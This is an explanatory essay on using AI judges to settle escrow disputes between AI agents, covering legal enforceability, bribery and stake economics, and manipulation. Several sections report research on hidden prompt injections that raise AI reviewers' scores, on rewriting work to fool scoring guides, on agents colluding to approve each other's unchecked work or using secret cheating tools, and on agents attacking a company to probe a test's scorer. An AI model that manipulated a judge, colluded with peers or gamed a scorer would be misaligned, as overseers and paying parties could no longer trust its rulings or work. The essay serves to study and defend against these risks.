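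An arbitrator rarely has such an answer key. In one *DAYJOB* task, an agent must decide whether anything should stop an investment fund's first reports from going to the client. A share price in South African cents had been entered in the accounts as rand, which overstated the fund's holdings by about $25.7 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller problems, missed this one and reported that nothing else stood in the way. A judge given the right criterion could spot the omission immediately, but one with only the order and the report would have to find the error itself. The benchmark's judge, Claude Opus 4.8, is older than several of the agents it grades, and Finley and colleagues report no comparison between its verdicts and those of human graders.

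Statistical correction can't fully replace human checks either. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when a judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human-labelled cases needed by more than half.

Another proposed remedy is debate, in which two capable models argue for opposite answers and can point out each other's mistakes before a weaker judge chooses between them. In experiments, debate has helped judges most clearly when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge hadn't read. The gains have been less consistent when the judge had the same information as the debaters. These experiments mostly used questions with known answers, and none appears to have involved a disputed delivery.

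An escrow dispute already has two agents with opposing interests, and the mailing list is too long for a judge to read in full. The client's agent could point to 20 addresses it says are wrong, and the provider's agent could show that five of them match the agreed database. The judge would then need to check only those records. Debate helps less in deciding whether 6% is an acceptable error rate. Neither agent can quote a record that settles that question, so the more persuasive one might win.

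Debate might also make a panel's judges more likely to make the same mistakes. When Kohli asked the nine models to reason step by step before answering, their error correlation rose from 0.39 to 0.46 and the panel's accuracy fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. Reading the same two arguments could have a similar effect on judges, though nobody seems to have tested this. A platform could test it by having one panel decide past disputes with the agents' arguments and another decide the same disputes from the order and the file alone.

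## Can a party manipulate or capture the judge?

A judge that errs by accident in 10% of cases may err far more often when one side tries to cause errors. In the $400 mailing list dispute, the provider could hide instructions to the judge in its file, tailor the delivery to the judge's scoring guide, arrange for a friendly evaluator, or pay for a favourable ruling. Nobody appears to have published a test of these methods on escrow disputes. The closest evidence comes from AI systems that review scientific papers, compare chatbot answers or check each other's work.

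### Instructions hidden in the evidence

A language model receives its instructions and the material it has to judge as one stream of text. Developers train models to treat the two differently, but nothing strictly separates them, so a sentence in the delivered file that addresses the judge can work as an instruction. Researchers call this prompt injection. An AI arbitrator can't prevent it by ignoring what the parties send, because it has to read their evidence to decide the dispute.

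Researchers have already tried to manipulate AI reviewers of scientific papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes a July 2025 audit that found 18 papers containing hidden requests for AI reviewers to assess them favourably.

In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) measured how well such requests work. They gave 12 models 898 papers from two AI conferences, with and without an instruction that software would read but a person looking at the page would not see. With the instruction, Gemini 3 Flash gave 8 or more to about 71% of the papers it had originally scored below 8 out of 10, while GPT-5.4 did so for fewer than 2%. Age doesn't fully explain the gap, because Claude Haiku 4.5 is older than Gemini 3 Flash but raised fewer than 8% to that level in each of the three sets of papers.

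Gemini 3 Flash was the most sensitive to the instruction's wording, and the strongest version determined nearly every outcome. A model that does not follow one wording may therefore still follow another.

Newer and larger models generally resist manipulation better. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested four kinds of attack on five models that are now old. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, inserted a note addressed to the evaluator into the worse of two answers and counted how many correct verdicts the note reversed. He tested ordinary language models and 14 decision models, which are cheap systems that return a probability for each question without writing text.

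| Study | Judge | What counted as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maloyan and Namiot | GPT-4 | Score moved by two points, or verdict changed | 29–46%, depending on the attack |
| Maloyan and Namiot | Gemma 3 4B, a small open model | Same | 56–74% |
| Li and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Low-scoring paper raised to 8 or more | 71% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Same | 1.8% |
| Subramanian | Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 | Correct verdict reversed | 0.4–2.3% |
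| Subramanian | 14 decision models | Same | 0–49% |
| Subramanian | Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model | Same | 77% |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the studies defined success differently. But Subramanian's results show that a judge can do well on other measures and still be easy to manipulate. Jev, one of the decision models, had the best-calibrated confidence of any judge he tested, yet the note reversed 23% of its correct verdicts. A platform that chose a judge for its price and calibration could end up with one that is just as easy to manipulate.

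Even the low rates are at best somewhat reassuring. Subramanian wrote the notes himself and used the same ones for every model, whereas a determined attacker might adapt them to each. An attempt also costs almost nothing. If a provider is certain to lose the $400 on the merits, a 2% chance of reversing the ruling is worth $8 to it, so it has a reason to try unless it risks a penalty.

An automatic penalty could also punish a provider for text that the client or a stranger wrote. One of the 10,000 customer records the client supplied could already contain text addressed to the judge, and the provider might faithfully copy it into its own file. If both parties agreed on a hash of the source file before work started, the arbitrator could check whether the text came from that file.

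### What the defences achieve

Filters stop some attacks. Maloyan and Namiot tested checks for statistically unusual text, phrases common in known attacks, and content that a separate model flagged as suspicious. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey that summarises their results, reports that attacks got past individual defences 32% to 67% of the time. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that 42% of attacks succeeded against the combined defences. This second paper uses the same types of attack and apparently the same data, so it adds little independent support.

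A broader comparison, *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025), covered 15 attacks and eight defences. No single defence was best on all three of security, usefulness and cost. The researchers also found previously unreported weaknesses in a judge that Alibaba runs on its commercial AI platform.

Committees of seven different models gave the best result in the survey, reducing the attack success rate to as little as 10% to 19%. A smaller panel helps much more when each member already resists most attacks. If an attack has a 45% chance of succeeding against each of three judges, independently, it captures a majority about 43% of the time. With a 5% chance against each, that falls to less than 1%. Real judges are not fully independent. Maloyan and Namiot found that attacks developed against one model also worked on another 50% to 63% of the time.

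Narrower questions help too. When Subramanian replaced "which answer is better?" with a checklist of yes-or-no questions, the success rate fell for all but one of the nine vulnerable decision models. For the mailing list, a platform could give the judge only the error count, not the file. The judge would still see the parties' written statements, but a person can check two short statements in full, as long as the platform shows the judge exactly the same text.

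The judge's instructions also need protection. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* found that attacks on those instructions were considerably more effective than attacks through submitted content. Fixing the prompts in a Procedure Manifest would prevent one party from changing them after the parties sign, but it wouldn't protect a party that had agreed to a slanted prompt.

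### Work written for the scoring guide

A provider can influence an AI judge without using hidden prompts. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) had an AI system revise scientific papers to raise their scores from AI reviewers, which used the published guidelines of major AI conferences. The system could rewrite the abstract, the discussion and the account of earlier work, but it could not change the experiments, figures, equations or results. After each round of reviews, it kept the changes that had raised the scores, for up to eight rounds.

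Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10 across three reviewer models, and 75% of papers gained at least one point. Changing how a paper presented its contribution raised scores much more than ordinary polishing did. The reviewer models also tended to treat a weakness as solved if the paper discussed it. Drawing attention to strengths worked more reliably than answering criticisms, which often backfired.

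Some of the gain may be deserved, because clearer writing can make a paper better. A one-point gain doesn't always change a decision, although some papers crossed the borderline for acceptance. The three reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. None is recent, and newer models may raise their scores less.

In the mailing list dispute, a provider could leave the 600 bad addresses in and attach a thoughtful note on "residual address uncertainty". A judge with the same weakness might give credit for the note. The Procedure Manifest makes this easier, because a provider that can run the judges before delivery can rewrite the note until they approve.

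Agents may also look for such opportunities without being told to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face during a July test seemed mainly motivated by wanting to understand how the test's scorer worked.

Keeping the scoring guide secret would make tuning work to it harder, but then an honest provider wouldn't know what the client had agreed to pay for. Hidden tests are a better compromise, because the provider knows the criteria but not the test cases. The judge could also assess the file before seeing the provider's description of it. That separation isn't possible for work such as a market summary, because the presentation is part of what the client ordered.

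### Choosing a friendly evaluator

Controlling the evaluator is simpler than fooling it. Under ERC-8183, a client can name itself as evaluator, and a provider can act as evaluator through a second address. The contract can check that two roles have different addresses, but it can't check whether different people control them, as a developer pointed out in the forum discussion of the standard by Crapis and colleagues.

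That developer's own project, which was running on a test network, instead draws the evaluator at random, so the client can't choose who judges its order. Candidates with larger stakes are more likely to be drawn, as in Kleros, and all candidates must wait 24 hours before they can receive jobs. For cases where the draw picks the provider's known address, participants in the discussion favoured redrawing a limited number of times over cancelling an innocent client's job.

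Random selection still leaves a dishonest provider some chance of drawing its own evaluator. Suppose that it controls a fraction s of the staked tokens under other names. A single evaluator will be its own with probability s. If a panel of three decides by majority and each seat is a separate draw, the provider controls the panel with probability

3s² − 2s³.

| Provider's share of the stakes | Controls a single evaluator | Controls a panel of three |
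|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 10.4% |
| 30% | 30% | 21.6% |

Those chances can make fraud profitable. Suppose a provider with 10% of the stakes delivers an empty file for every $400 job, and honest evaluators always reject it. With a single evaluator, the provider collects an average of $40 a job. If it also forfeits a $40 bond each time it loses, it still makes about $4 a job. With the same bond and a panel of three, it loses about $28 a job. Random selection therefore works best with a panel and a bond. Small new platforms are the least protected, because a modest stake can buy a large share of their evaluator pool.

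### When the judge and a party run on the same model

No experiment appears to have tested whether an AI judge awards money more often to a party that runs on the same model as the judge, or on another model from the same company. Results from related studies are mixed.

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, put five models in situations where they could comfort or help another agent, and labelled that agent with its model's name. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did more for agents from their own model family, while Grok 4.3 did less for its own. Averaged over all the situations, models treated their own family and other families differently by up to 13 percentage points. The researchers don't know what caused this difference, and offering comfort or giving up a place in a computing queue is quite different from ruling on a claim.

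*VirtualCrime* (2026) had four AI judges score the same 374 steps taken by other models in simulated crimes. None favoured models from its own provider, but only five of the 32 pairings of judge and model involved a shared provider, so the study could have missed a small preference.

A platform could cheaply test whether the parties' model names affect its judge's rulings. It could submit the same past disputes twice, swapping the names the second time, and count how many rulings change. Until then, it can remove the names, although a party's writing style may still reveal its model.

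A shared model also makes it easier for a party to run a copy of the judge and test its evidence in private as often as it likes. Yang and colleagues used the same model for their revising system and the reviewer it was meant to impress. If anyone can rent or download the judge's model, every party can run these tests, so keeping the judge on a different model from the parties wouldn't prevent them.

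### Collusion that outlasts its cause

Agents that judge one another repeatedly can also get into the habit of approving each other's work. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) studied pairs of agents that checked each other's programming tasks over many rounds. Under the rules, an agent could accept its partner's work only after seeing the complete record, but the record was too long for the message limit. The reward usually favoured accepting the work anyway. An earlier study, which Cahyono cites, found that agents in this setting came to break the rule together in 94% of trials across ten models.

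Cahyono waited until pairs of agents had twice broken the rule by accepting each other's work, then changed one condition at a time. When told that the reward had stopped, pairs of GPT-6 Luna agents still accepted each other's work in 56% of rounds, and pairs of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agents did so in every round. Replacing one agent with a new one stopped the mutual approval only when there was no reward. With the reward in place, mutual approval returned within five rounds in 69 of 90 trials, even though the new agent ran on a different model. A fine for each improper acceptance had no significant effect.

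Two changes did work. Erasing both agents' memory ended the behaviour in every case. When the agents could send complete records, those that had been approving each other's work accepted deliberately faulty work in only two of 135 cases.

"Collusion" may be too strong a word for this, since many of the agents seem to have learned a bad habit rather than made a deal, and a rule that was impossible to follow led them to it. They were also judging each other, unlike an independent arbitrator, so the results matter most for marketplaces where the same agents take turns as provider and evaluator. Such a marketplace should start every case with a judge that has no memory of the parties. It should also avoid asking a judge to approve work it can't inspect, as may happen on Abba Baba when a delivery is encrypted.

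The evidence for deliberate collusion is more mixed. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents accepted secret tools for cheating their competitors while acknowledging that the tools were unfair. *Colosseum* (2026) gave pairs of agents a private channel without suggesting that they misuse it, and 58% of models gained some advantage for the pair. That figure counts any gain above zero, which about half the models could have shown by chance alone if the channel had made no difference. When the researchers prompted the agents to collude, the share rose to 79%.

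### How large a stake deters a bribe

A party could bribe the person who runs an AI judge, even though the model itself can't benefit from a bribe. That person may control the prompt, the choice of runs and the answer that reaches the contract. If the judge is a human arbitrator, a party could bribe the arbitrator directly.

Let S be the judge's stake, p the chance that someone detects a corrupt ruling, L the future income that the judge expects to lose by taking the bribe, and B the bribe. A judge who cares only about money refuses if

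pS + L > B.

A judge with a $200 stake, a 25% chance of being caught and no future income to lose would lose $50 on average by taking a bribe. A provider with an even chance of winning the $400 honestly would gain $200 on average from a guaranteed win, so it could offer the judge well over $50 and still profit.

| Chance of detection | Largest bribe that a $200 stake deters | Stake needed to deter a $200 bribe |
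|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $2,000 |
| 25% | $50 | $800 |
| 50% | $100 | $400 |

The stake also has to cover every case the judge has open at the same time, because the contract can confiscate it only once. Suppose a judge with a $200 stake takes bribes in ten cases, each with an independent 25% chance of detection. The judge has about a 94% chance of being caught at least once, so the expected loss is $189, which deters bribes of only up to about $19 per case. Deterring ten $200 bribes would require a stake of about $2,120. If a single investigation had a 25% chance of exposing all ten bribes and otherwise exposed none, the stake would have to be $8,000.

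To deter bribery, a platform can limit the total value of a judge's open cases to a fraction of the judge's stake. It should also hold the stake until the audit and appeal period ends, or a judge could take a bribe and withdraw the stake before the ruling is reviewed.

Raising the chance of detection usually costs less than raising the stake. If a human reviewer costs $30, auditing a quarter of all rulings adds an average of $7.50 to each dispute. But audits detect wrong rulings, which honest judges also make. If a platform confiscates the whole $200 stake whenever an audit finds a mistake, an honest judge who errs 10% of the time loses $5 per case on average (0.25 × 0.10 × $200). Under ADRP, the three judges of a $400 dispute share $8, or about $2.67 each, so honest judges would lose money and leave. Confiscating stakes only for proven misconduct would make honest judges safer, but it would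 also lower the chance of detection, because a corrupt ruling on whether a 6% error rate is too high looks just like an honest one.

An auditor can detect manipulation more easily by rerunning the decision, as Gensyn's software is meant to allow. The deterrent is therefore strongest for operators of reproducible AI judges and weakest for any judge, human or AI, whose reasoning nobody else can repeat.

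### Whether reputation can replace a stake

L in the formula is the value of the judge's good reputation. A judge who expects to earn fees for years has that income to lose, even without a deposit. This works only if it is hard for judges to fake a good record or escape a bad one.

Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers on ERC-8004, the public registry where agents can rate one another. For each address that had left a rating, they identified the wallet that first sent it money for network fees, then followed the chain of funding wallets back to its origin. They flagged reviewers with a common origin as probably coordinated.

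| Blockchain | Reviewers | Flagged as coordinated | Rated agents with no rating left once flagged ones are removed | Median cost of a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 618 | 73.5% | 15.8% | 5.5 cents |
| BNB Smart Chain | 76 | 59.2% | 77.9% | 0.42 cents |
| Base | 3,073 | 90.6% | 86.8% | 0.27 cents |

A shared funding source doesn't prove that reviewers coordinated, since two honest reviewers might have bought their first tokens from the same exchange. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent leaving the same scores and labels, which looks automated. A careful cheat could fund each wallet separately to avoid this link.

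The registry stops an agent's registered owner from rating it but requires no proof that a reviewer has dealt with the agent. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain came with no record of a payment or a task. One top rating was enough to raise the median agent's average above 90 out of 100. The registry also accepts numbers far outside the usual scale, so one extreme rating can ruin an average built from years of honest reviews.

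At these prices, a hundred favourable ratings on Base would cost about 27 cents, compared with $200 for a stake. A judge who loses a good reputation can therefore replace it for almost nothing, and L shrinks to the income lost while the new address waits to qualify. The study doesn't show that fake ratings have caused anyone to lose money, and it covers agents in general rather than judges.

Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the mean, limiting the influence of wallets with a common source of funds, and tying each rating to a verifiable payment or task. Proof of payment would offer limited protection, because most x402 payments already go from a wallet to itself or between linked wallets. Random audit results would be a more useful record for a judge, since neither the judge nor its associates can write them.

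### Limiting what a captured judge can do

No safeguard here prevents every kind of interference, so the amount a captured judge can redirect also matters. An ERC-8183 evaluator can award the whole $400 to whichever party bribed it. Lowering that limit would reduce the reward for corruption. If an AI judge could redirect no more than $50 without a human's agreement, no single ruling would be worth a bribe large enough to outweigh a $200 stake. The parties would then need a human's agreement to redirect most of the payment for a $400 job, but not to refund $24.

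The platform should also give an AI judge no wallet or web access and limit it to a fixed list of answers, so that a hidden instruction could cause nothing worse than a wrong ruling.

Human appeal also limits the damage by making a corrupt ruling less valuable to the party that buys it. If appeals corrected 80% of corrupt rulings, a bought ruling for $400 would be worth only $80 on average, before any penalty. The appeal has to be different in kind from the first hearing. ADRP's second panel of AI judges would read the same file as the first, so an instruction that captured one panel could capture the other. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes betting markets with an AI judge, in which traders can profit by challenging the judge's mistakes, but it acknowledges that the judge could still be a single point of failure.

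A human reading the page wouldn't act on text that only software can see, but might trust an AI summary that the text had influenced, so the human should start from the original file. A persuasive agent may also sway the human, or a party may bribe them. Corrupting both the AI and human stages would at least require two different methods, and a briber would have to find the human in time. Drawing that person at random after the appeal begins, from a pool of people whose stakes cover their open cases, would make bribery harder.

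None of this helps with jobs too small to be worth disputing. An attacker who finds wording that fools a cheap judge can reuse it on thousands of these jobs. Random audits are the main protection because they don't depend on a complaint.

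## Does the ruling bind the people behind the agents?

An escrow contract carries out a ruling whether or not a court would accept it. If an AI judge awards the provider the $400 for the mailing list, the contract pays at once, even if someone manipulated the judge or the client never had a chance to respond. A court usually can't reverse the transfer, but according to the American Arbitration Association's *Blockchain & Web3 Disputes*, an arbitration award or court order can require a new transaction that redistributes the money.

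Lehmann's *The New York Convention's Borderline* mentions the view that self-enforcing contracts make the legal question irrelevant. This is largely correct for small jobs, because few companies would hire a lawyer over $400. The law matters more when the loser wants to reopen the case or the winner wants more than the escrow holds. For example, only a court could force the provider's principal to reimburse the $600 that the client company might have wasted on letters to the bad addresses.

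A ruling that legally counts as an arbitration award normally stops the loser from arguing the same dispute again. If it doesn't count as one, the company can sue for its $400, although the provider may reply that both sides promised to accept the judge's decision.

### The companies as parties to the contract

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't owe money or appear in court. The parties to the mailing list contract are the two principals. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that nearly every US state has adopted, electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the resulting terms. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* also cites E-SIGN, a federal law that gives effect to electronic signatures, and a 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting, which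 applies only in countries that enact it.

The client company therefore can't escape the contract merely because none of its staff read the order. It has a better argument if the agent lacked authority. Under agency law, a human employee can bind an employer by acting within the authority the employer gave them, or led the other side to believe it had given them. Those rules traditionally require the agent to be a person, but courts may well apply them to software by analogy.

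If so, a spending limit protects the company better when the provider can see it. A provider dealing with an agent that holds thousands of dollars has little reason to suspect a private $50 limit. If the limit appeared in a signed AP2 mandate, the provider's software could have checked it. The company might also approve the order afterwards, for example by knowingly using the list for its mailing. A hijacked agent is a harder case. The company never wanted the order, but it chose the software and gave it the money, and section 14 doesn't specify who should bear the loss.

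An agent that lacked authority to place an order may also have lacked authority to accept the arbitration clause in it. US courts, rather than arbitrators, generally decide whether the parties ever made an arbitration agreement, so a principal who raises this objection could move the whole dispute to court. ADRP reduces this risk by having the principals sign the arbitration terms themselves before their agents trade.

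### What a court needs before it enforces an award

In the United States, the Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 makes agreements to arbitrate as enforceable as other contracts. If the parties agreed that a court may enter judgment on the award, the winner has a year to ask the court to confirm it. The court must confirm it unless the loser shows a serious defect. Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards* quotes the main defects, which include fraud, a biased or corrupt arbitrator, a refusal to hear important evidence, and an arbitrator who exceeded the powers the parties gave, but do not include a wrong decision.

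The American Arbitration Association's standard clause includes consent to a court judgment on the award. An ERC-8183 job does not include such a clause, though the parties can agree to one elsewhere. Without an agreement to arbitrate, an evaluator's approval would probably not count as an arbitration award, even though it still releases the payment.

If the two companies are in different countries, the winner can rely on the New York Convention, a 1958 treaty under which more than 170 countries enforce one another's arbitration awards. Article V lets a court refuse to enforce an award if the loser had no proper notice or could not present its case, if the procedure departed from the parties' agreement, if a court in the country where the award was made has set it aside, or if enforcement would violate public policy.

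The parties also need to find the right court. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, the loser of an arbitration claimed that the arbitrator had handed his job to AI. According to Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration*, the loser alleged that the arbitrator had talked of using ChatGPT to write an article, had wanted to finish before a trip, and had issued a 29-page award shortly after the final briefs, including facts absent from the record. The federal court dismissed the case without considering the AI question. According to LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026), the Act does not itself give federal courts jurisdiction, and the claim was too small to qualify as a dispute between citizens of different states, which requires more than $75,000. A domestic fight over the mailing list would therefore belong in a state court.

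### Notice, and a chance to answer

Very fast arbitration may not give the person or company behind an agent a fair hearing. Abba Baba allows five seconds for evidence once a dispute starts. A company that lost could argue that this gave it no real opportunity to respond. The winner could answer that the loser chose the platform, knew the rule and ran an agent able to respond in time. No court appears to have ruled on this. A platform that wants its decisions to survive a challenge would be safer notifying a person at each company and allowing at least a day for evidence, although that gives up much of the speed.

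An AI judge can also treat the parties unfairly by relying on something neither of them has seen. It might recall from its training data that mailing companies accept a 2% error rate, and rule for the client on that basis. English courts have set aside a human arbitrator's award over a finding that nobody had put to the relevant witness. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) predicts that English courts could also set aside an award that cites invented authorities, if the result might well have been different without them. A platform could avoid the problem by showing both sides the draft ruling and letting them reply before the contract pays.

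Parties have to check each other's submissions too. Under English law, a party that could have discovered a defect with reasonable diligence, but took part without objecting, loses the right to complain later. Mayer Brown warns that this rule could cover an opponent's fictitious citations, because checking a citation takes only minutes.

### Whether an arbitrator must be human

National laws differ, and several were written before anyone considered an AI arbitrator. The table's sources are Mayer Brown for France, Kessler's *Can AI be an arbitrator?* for England, and the Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Debate* for the Netherlands and the New York Convention.

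| Law | Could an AI system be the arbitrator? |
|---|---|
| France | No. Article 1450 of the civil procedure code reserves the role for natural persons |
| Netherlands | No. Article 1023 of the arbitration law requires a human, so a court could set the decision aside or treat it as non-existent |
| England | Probably not, because of how Parliament worded the Arbitration Act 1996 |
| United States | Disputed. The Federal Arbitration Act doesn't define an arbitrator |
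| New York Convention | The text doesn't expressly require a human, but national law may |

The American argument against AI arbitrators is based on the wording of the Federal Arbitration Act. US courts often read a statute by what its words meant when Congress passed it, and Letters Blogatory cites two dictionaries, from 1910 and 1913, that define an arbitrator as a person. The Act also has arbitrators sign summonses and witnesses appear before them, and it lets courts cancel awards for corruption and misbehaviour, which are human failings. On this reading, the parties can't change the meaning by agreement, so Congress would have to amend the Act. *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026) also concludes that courts can't enforce purely AI-generated awards under the current Act.

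*Don't Kill the Baby!* (Broyde and Mei, 2024) argues instead that the Act lets parties choose AI-driven arbitration by contract. Law professor Amy Schmitz, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, points out that the Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms. The blog's lawyer accepts that US courts have sometimes given the parties' wishes more weight than he thinks proper, and he isn't confident his view would prevail. These are all predictions, and no US court appears to have decided whether to confirm an award made by AI alone.

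Experts are similarly divided over the New York Convention. In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate, Federico Ast, the founder of Kleros, argues that an award's legitimacy comes from consent and a sound procedure. His company would benefit if courts accepted this view. Sophie Nappert, an arbitrator, thinks the Convention may assume a human element even though its text doesn't mention one.

Kessler suggests that parties could agree in their contract to accept an AI system's decision, without calling it arbitration. A winner who was still owed money would then have to sue for breach of contract, which is slower than confirming an arbitration award. But in an escrow dispute the winner usually has the money already, so the clause would serve mainly as a defence if the loser sued.

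### The Quebec award with fictitious authorities

The clearest ruling so far, the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), concerns a human arbitrator who misused AI. A care provider had claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the provider's association had missed a 90-day deadline by years. His own reasoning relied on one article, three court decisions and one arbitration award, none of which existed.

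The court refused to review the arbitrator's reading of the law, because a legal mistake is no reason to cancel an award in Quebec. It still cancelled the award on 22 April 2026, because it concluded from the fictitious authorities that he had delegated his decision-making to an AI tool, so the parties had not received the procedure they agreed to. The court required no expert evidence that he had used AI. It ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

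The arbitrator has since given *Global Arbitration Review* a different account. According to Mayer Brown, he said he wrote the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool for extra authorities, which he didn't check. If so, the tool supplied justification for a decision he had already made. The court's reasoning still has some force, because an arbitrator who looks for supporting cases and finds none may change his mind. The court also said an award might survive if the AI's part was small or concerned a minor issue.

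The ruling protects the parties' choice of decision-maker, which could help a platform whose users knowingly chose an AI judge. If two companies name three models in a Procedure Manifest, the platform follows their agreement by running those models, but not if it quietly substitutes another. But a platform can't rely on this argument alone, because the Quebec Superior Court also stressed public confidence and cited guidelines that forbid judges to delegate decisions to a computer program.

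*The Honourable Mr Justice Claude* (Milo, 2026) recounts a South African case that shows how much consent can matter. In 1999, Milo, then a trainee, wrote the first draft of an arbitrator's award. The losing party complained that the arbitrator had delegated his job. The Supreme Court of Appeal disagreed, because the parties had agreed to an assistant's help, which could include preparing a draft under the arbitrator's direction. The arbitrator had also given his views beforehand and edited the draft substantially.

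That gives some support to arrangements like the AAA-ICDR's, in which both parties agree to an AI draft and a human arbitrator decides whether to sign it. It doesn't protect an arbitrator who signs without thinking. In the Kluwer Arbitration Blog debate, Ast would treat such a signature as a breach of the agreed procedure, as if the arbitrator had left the decision to an intern.

All three experts in that debate think consent has limits. Nappert thinks it can remove objections about procedure, but not those based on public policy. The EU AI Act adds another uncertainty. Akin Gump's *International Arbitration* (2026) notes that the Act's "high-risk" category includes some AI systems for alternative dispute resolution. Pietro Ortolani, the third expert, suggests that consent might not excuse a serious breach of the Act.

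### Terms that an agent can find and prove

Any of these legal arguments will be easier to settle if the parties can prove what they agreed to. The American Arbitration Association helped launch the Legal Context Protocol for this purpose on 24 June 2026, with Google, IBM and Circle among the founding contributors. Under the protocol, a business directs agents to its terms by publishing a small file at a standard web address.

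Before paying, an agent retrieves the terms and computes their hash. If the hash matches the one quoted for the transaction and the agent accepts the terms, the payment record includes the hash and each side keeps a copy. Either side can later recompute the hash to show which terms applied. The terms can specify the governing law and how the parties will resolve disputes.

A pre-launch draft on the Legal Context Protocol website describes four levels. At the lowest, an agent that finds the terms and goes ahead is treated as accepting them. The second adds the hash, and the third adds a digital signature. The highest connects the terms to services such as escrow and dispute resolution. The signature would be the best evidence of consent, especially if the terms include an unusual clause, such as one that gives an AI judge five seconds to collect evidence.

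The protocol doesn't choose the terms or the arbitrator, and it can't hold up a payment. The American Arbitration Association states that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable", and its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* adds that the protocol doesn't fix model mistakes or problems with an agent's authority. In the mailing list dispute, the hash would prove the order's wording, but a judge would still have to interpret it.

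A seller's published terms may also favour the seller. An agent that accepts whatever it finds could commit its principal to a distant court or a costly procedure, so the principal should tell it in advance which clauses to refuse. The association has its own interest in the outcome because it sells arbitration. It says it holds no seat on the committee that governs the protocol.

### What a card buyer can do

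A buyer who pays by card can often recover the money without going to court. Under the card networks' rules, the buyer's bank can reverse a payment if, for example, the goods never arrived or didn't match their description. The merchant can contest this reversal, called a chargeback. Like an escrow ruling, a chargeback moves money without settling who is legally entitled to it, so a merchant who loses the dispute may still be able to sue for the price.

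US law separately limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised payments. For credit cards, the limit is $50. For consumers' debit cards, Regulation E generally counts a payment as authorised if the consumer gave the card to the person who made it, even if that person overspent, until the consumer tells the bank that this person may no longer make payments. An agent that exceeds its instructions is rather like that person, but the drafters had people in mind, and it is uncertain how the rule applies to software. Regulation E wouldn't help the company that ordered the mailing list, because it covers only consumer accounts.

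The networks' new schemes for agents concentrate on identity and permission. Mastercard's *Level 2 Agentic Commerce* describes signed messages that identify an agent, and an American Express kit from April 2026 that lets cardholders link their cards to agents. The draft on the Legal Context Protocol website lists dispute resolution among the things that Visa's and Mastercard's agent schemes leave to others, though the protocol's creators have an interest in finding such a gap. Better proof of permission could weaken a buyer's case by making it harder to claim that a payment was unauthorised.

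Card refunds work partly because the merchant's bank knows who the merchant is and generally has to cover a chargeback if the merchant can't. An escrow contract has nobody in that position unless the parties add someone.

### Recovering money from an anonymous provider

Suppose the contract wrongly pays the $400 to a provider known only by its wallet address. The client company may have a good legal claim, but it doesn't know whom to sue. If it has a 20% chance of finding the provider's principal and collecting the full amount, the claim is worth $80 on average, less than most lawyers would charge to review the case. Circle can freeze USDC at an address, but the provider may have already moved the money, and a freeze doesn't return it to the client.

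Suing the people who made the ruling is also unlikely to work. Akin Gump notes that the AAA-ICDR's rules exclude arbitrators' liability. No such tradition protects a company that runs an AI judge, but its terms of service will probably limit its liability.

The parties can instead set money aside beforehand. Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Trust*, propose a settlement system called the Agentic Risk Standard. Some of them work for t54.ai and Virtuals, which build payment systems for agents. When the client risks only the fee, as with the mailing list, the system uses ordinary escrow. If the provider has to handle the client's money before anyone can check the result, an underwriter can insure that money for a premium and may require the provider to post collateral.

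In one example, an agent hires a provider to exchange $10 for Canadian dollars. The provider charges $2, an underwriter asks for a 20-cent premium, and the provider posts $1 as collateral. If the provider misuses the $10 in a way the policy covers, the underwriter pays the loss up to an agreed limit. If the user declines the insurance or the provider refuses to post collateral, the exchange goes ahead only if a human accepts the full risk.

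This system insures against bad work but not against wrong rulings, because the insurance depends on an evaluator's decision about whether the provider failed. An evaluator that wrongly approved the work would release the fee and defeat the insurance claim. Cover for wrong rulings would need a separate trigger, such as a successful appeal or an independent audit.

The premium for such cover could be low. Suppose clients dispute 5% of $400 jobs and the judge wrongly rules against them in 5% of those disputes. The average loss is 0.05 × 0.05 × $400, or $1 a job. An insurer would add its costs and profit. It would first need reliable figures for the judge's error rate, which hardly any platform has published.

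Anonymous parties could also stage a loss. In the currency example, one person could secretly control both the user and the provider, let the provider keep the $10, and claim on the policy. If the underwriter repaid the full $10, that person would gain $8.80 after losing the premium and the collateral. Collateral of $10 would remove the profit, but every honest provider would then have to lock up as much money as it handles.
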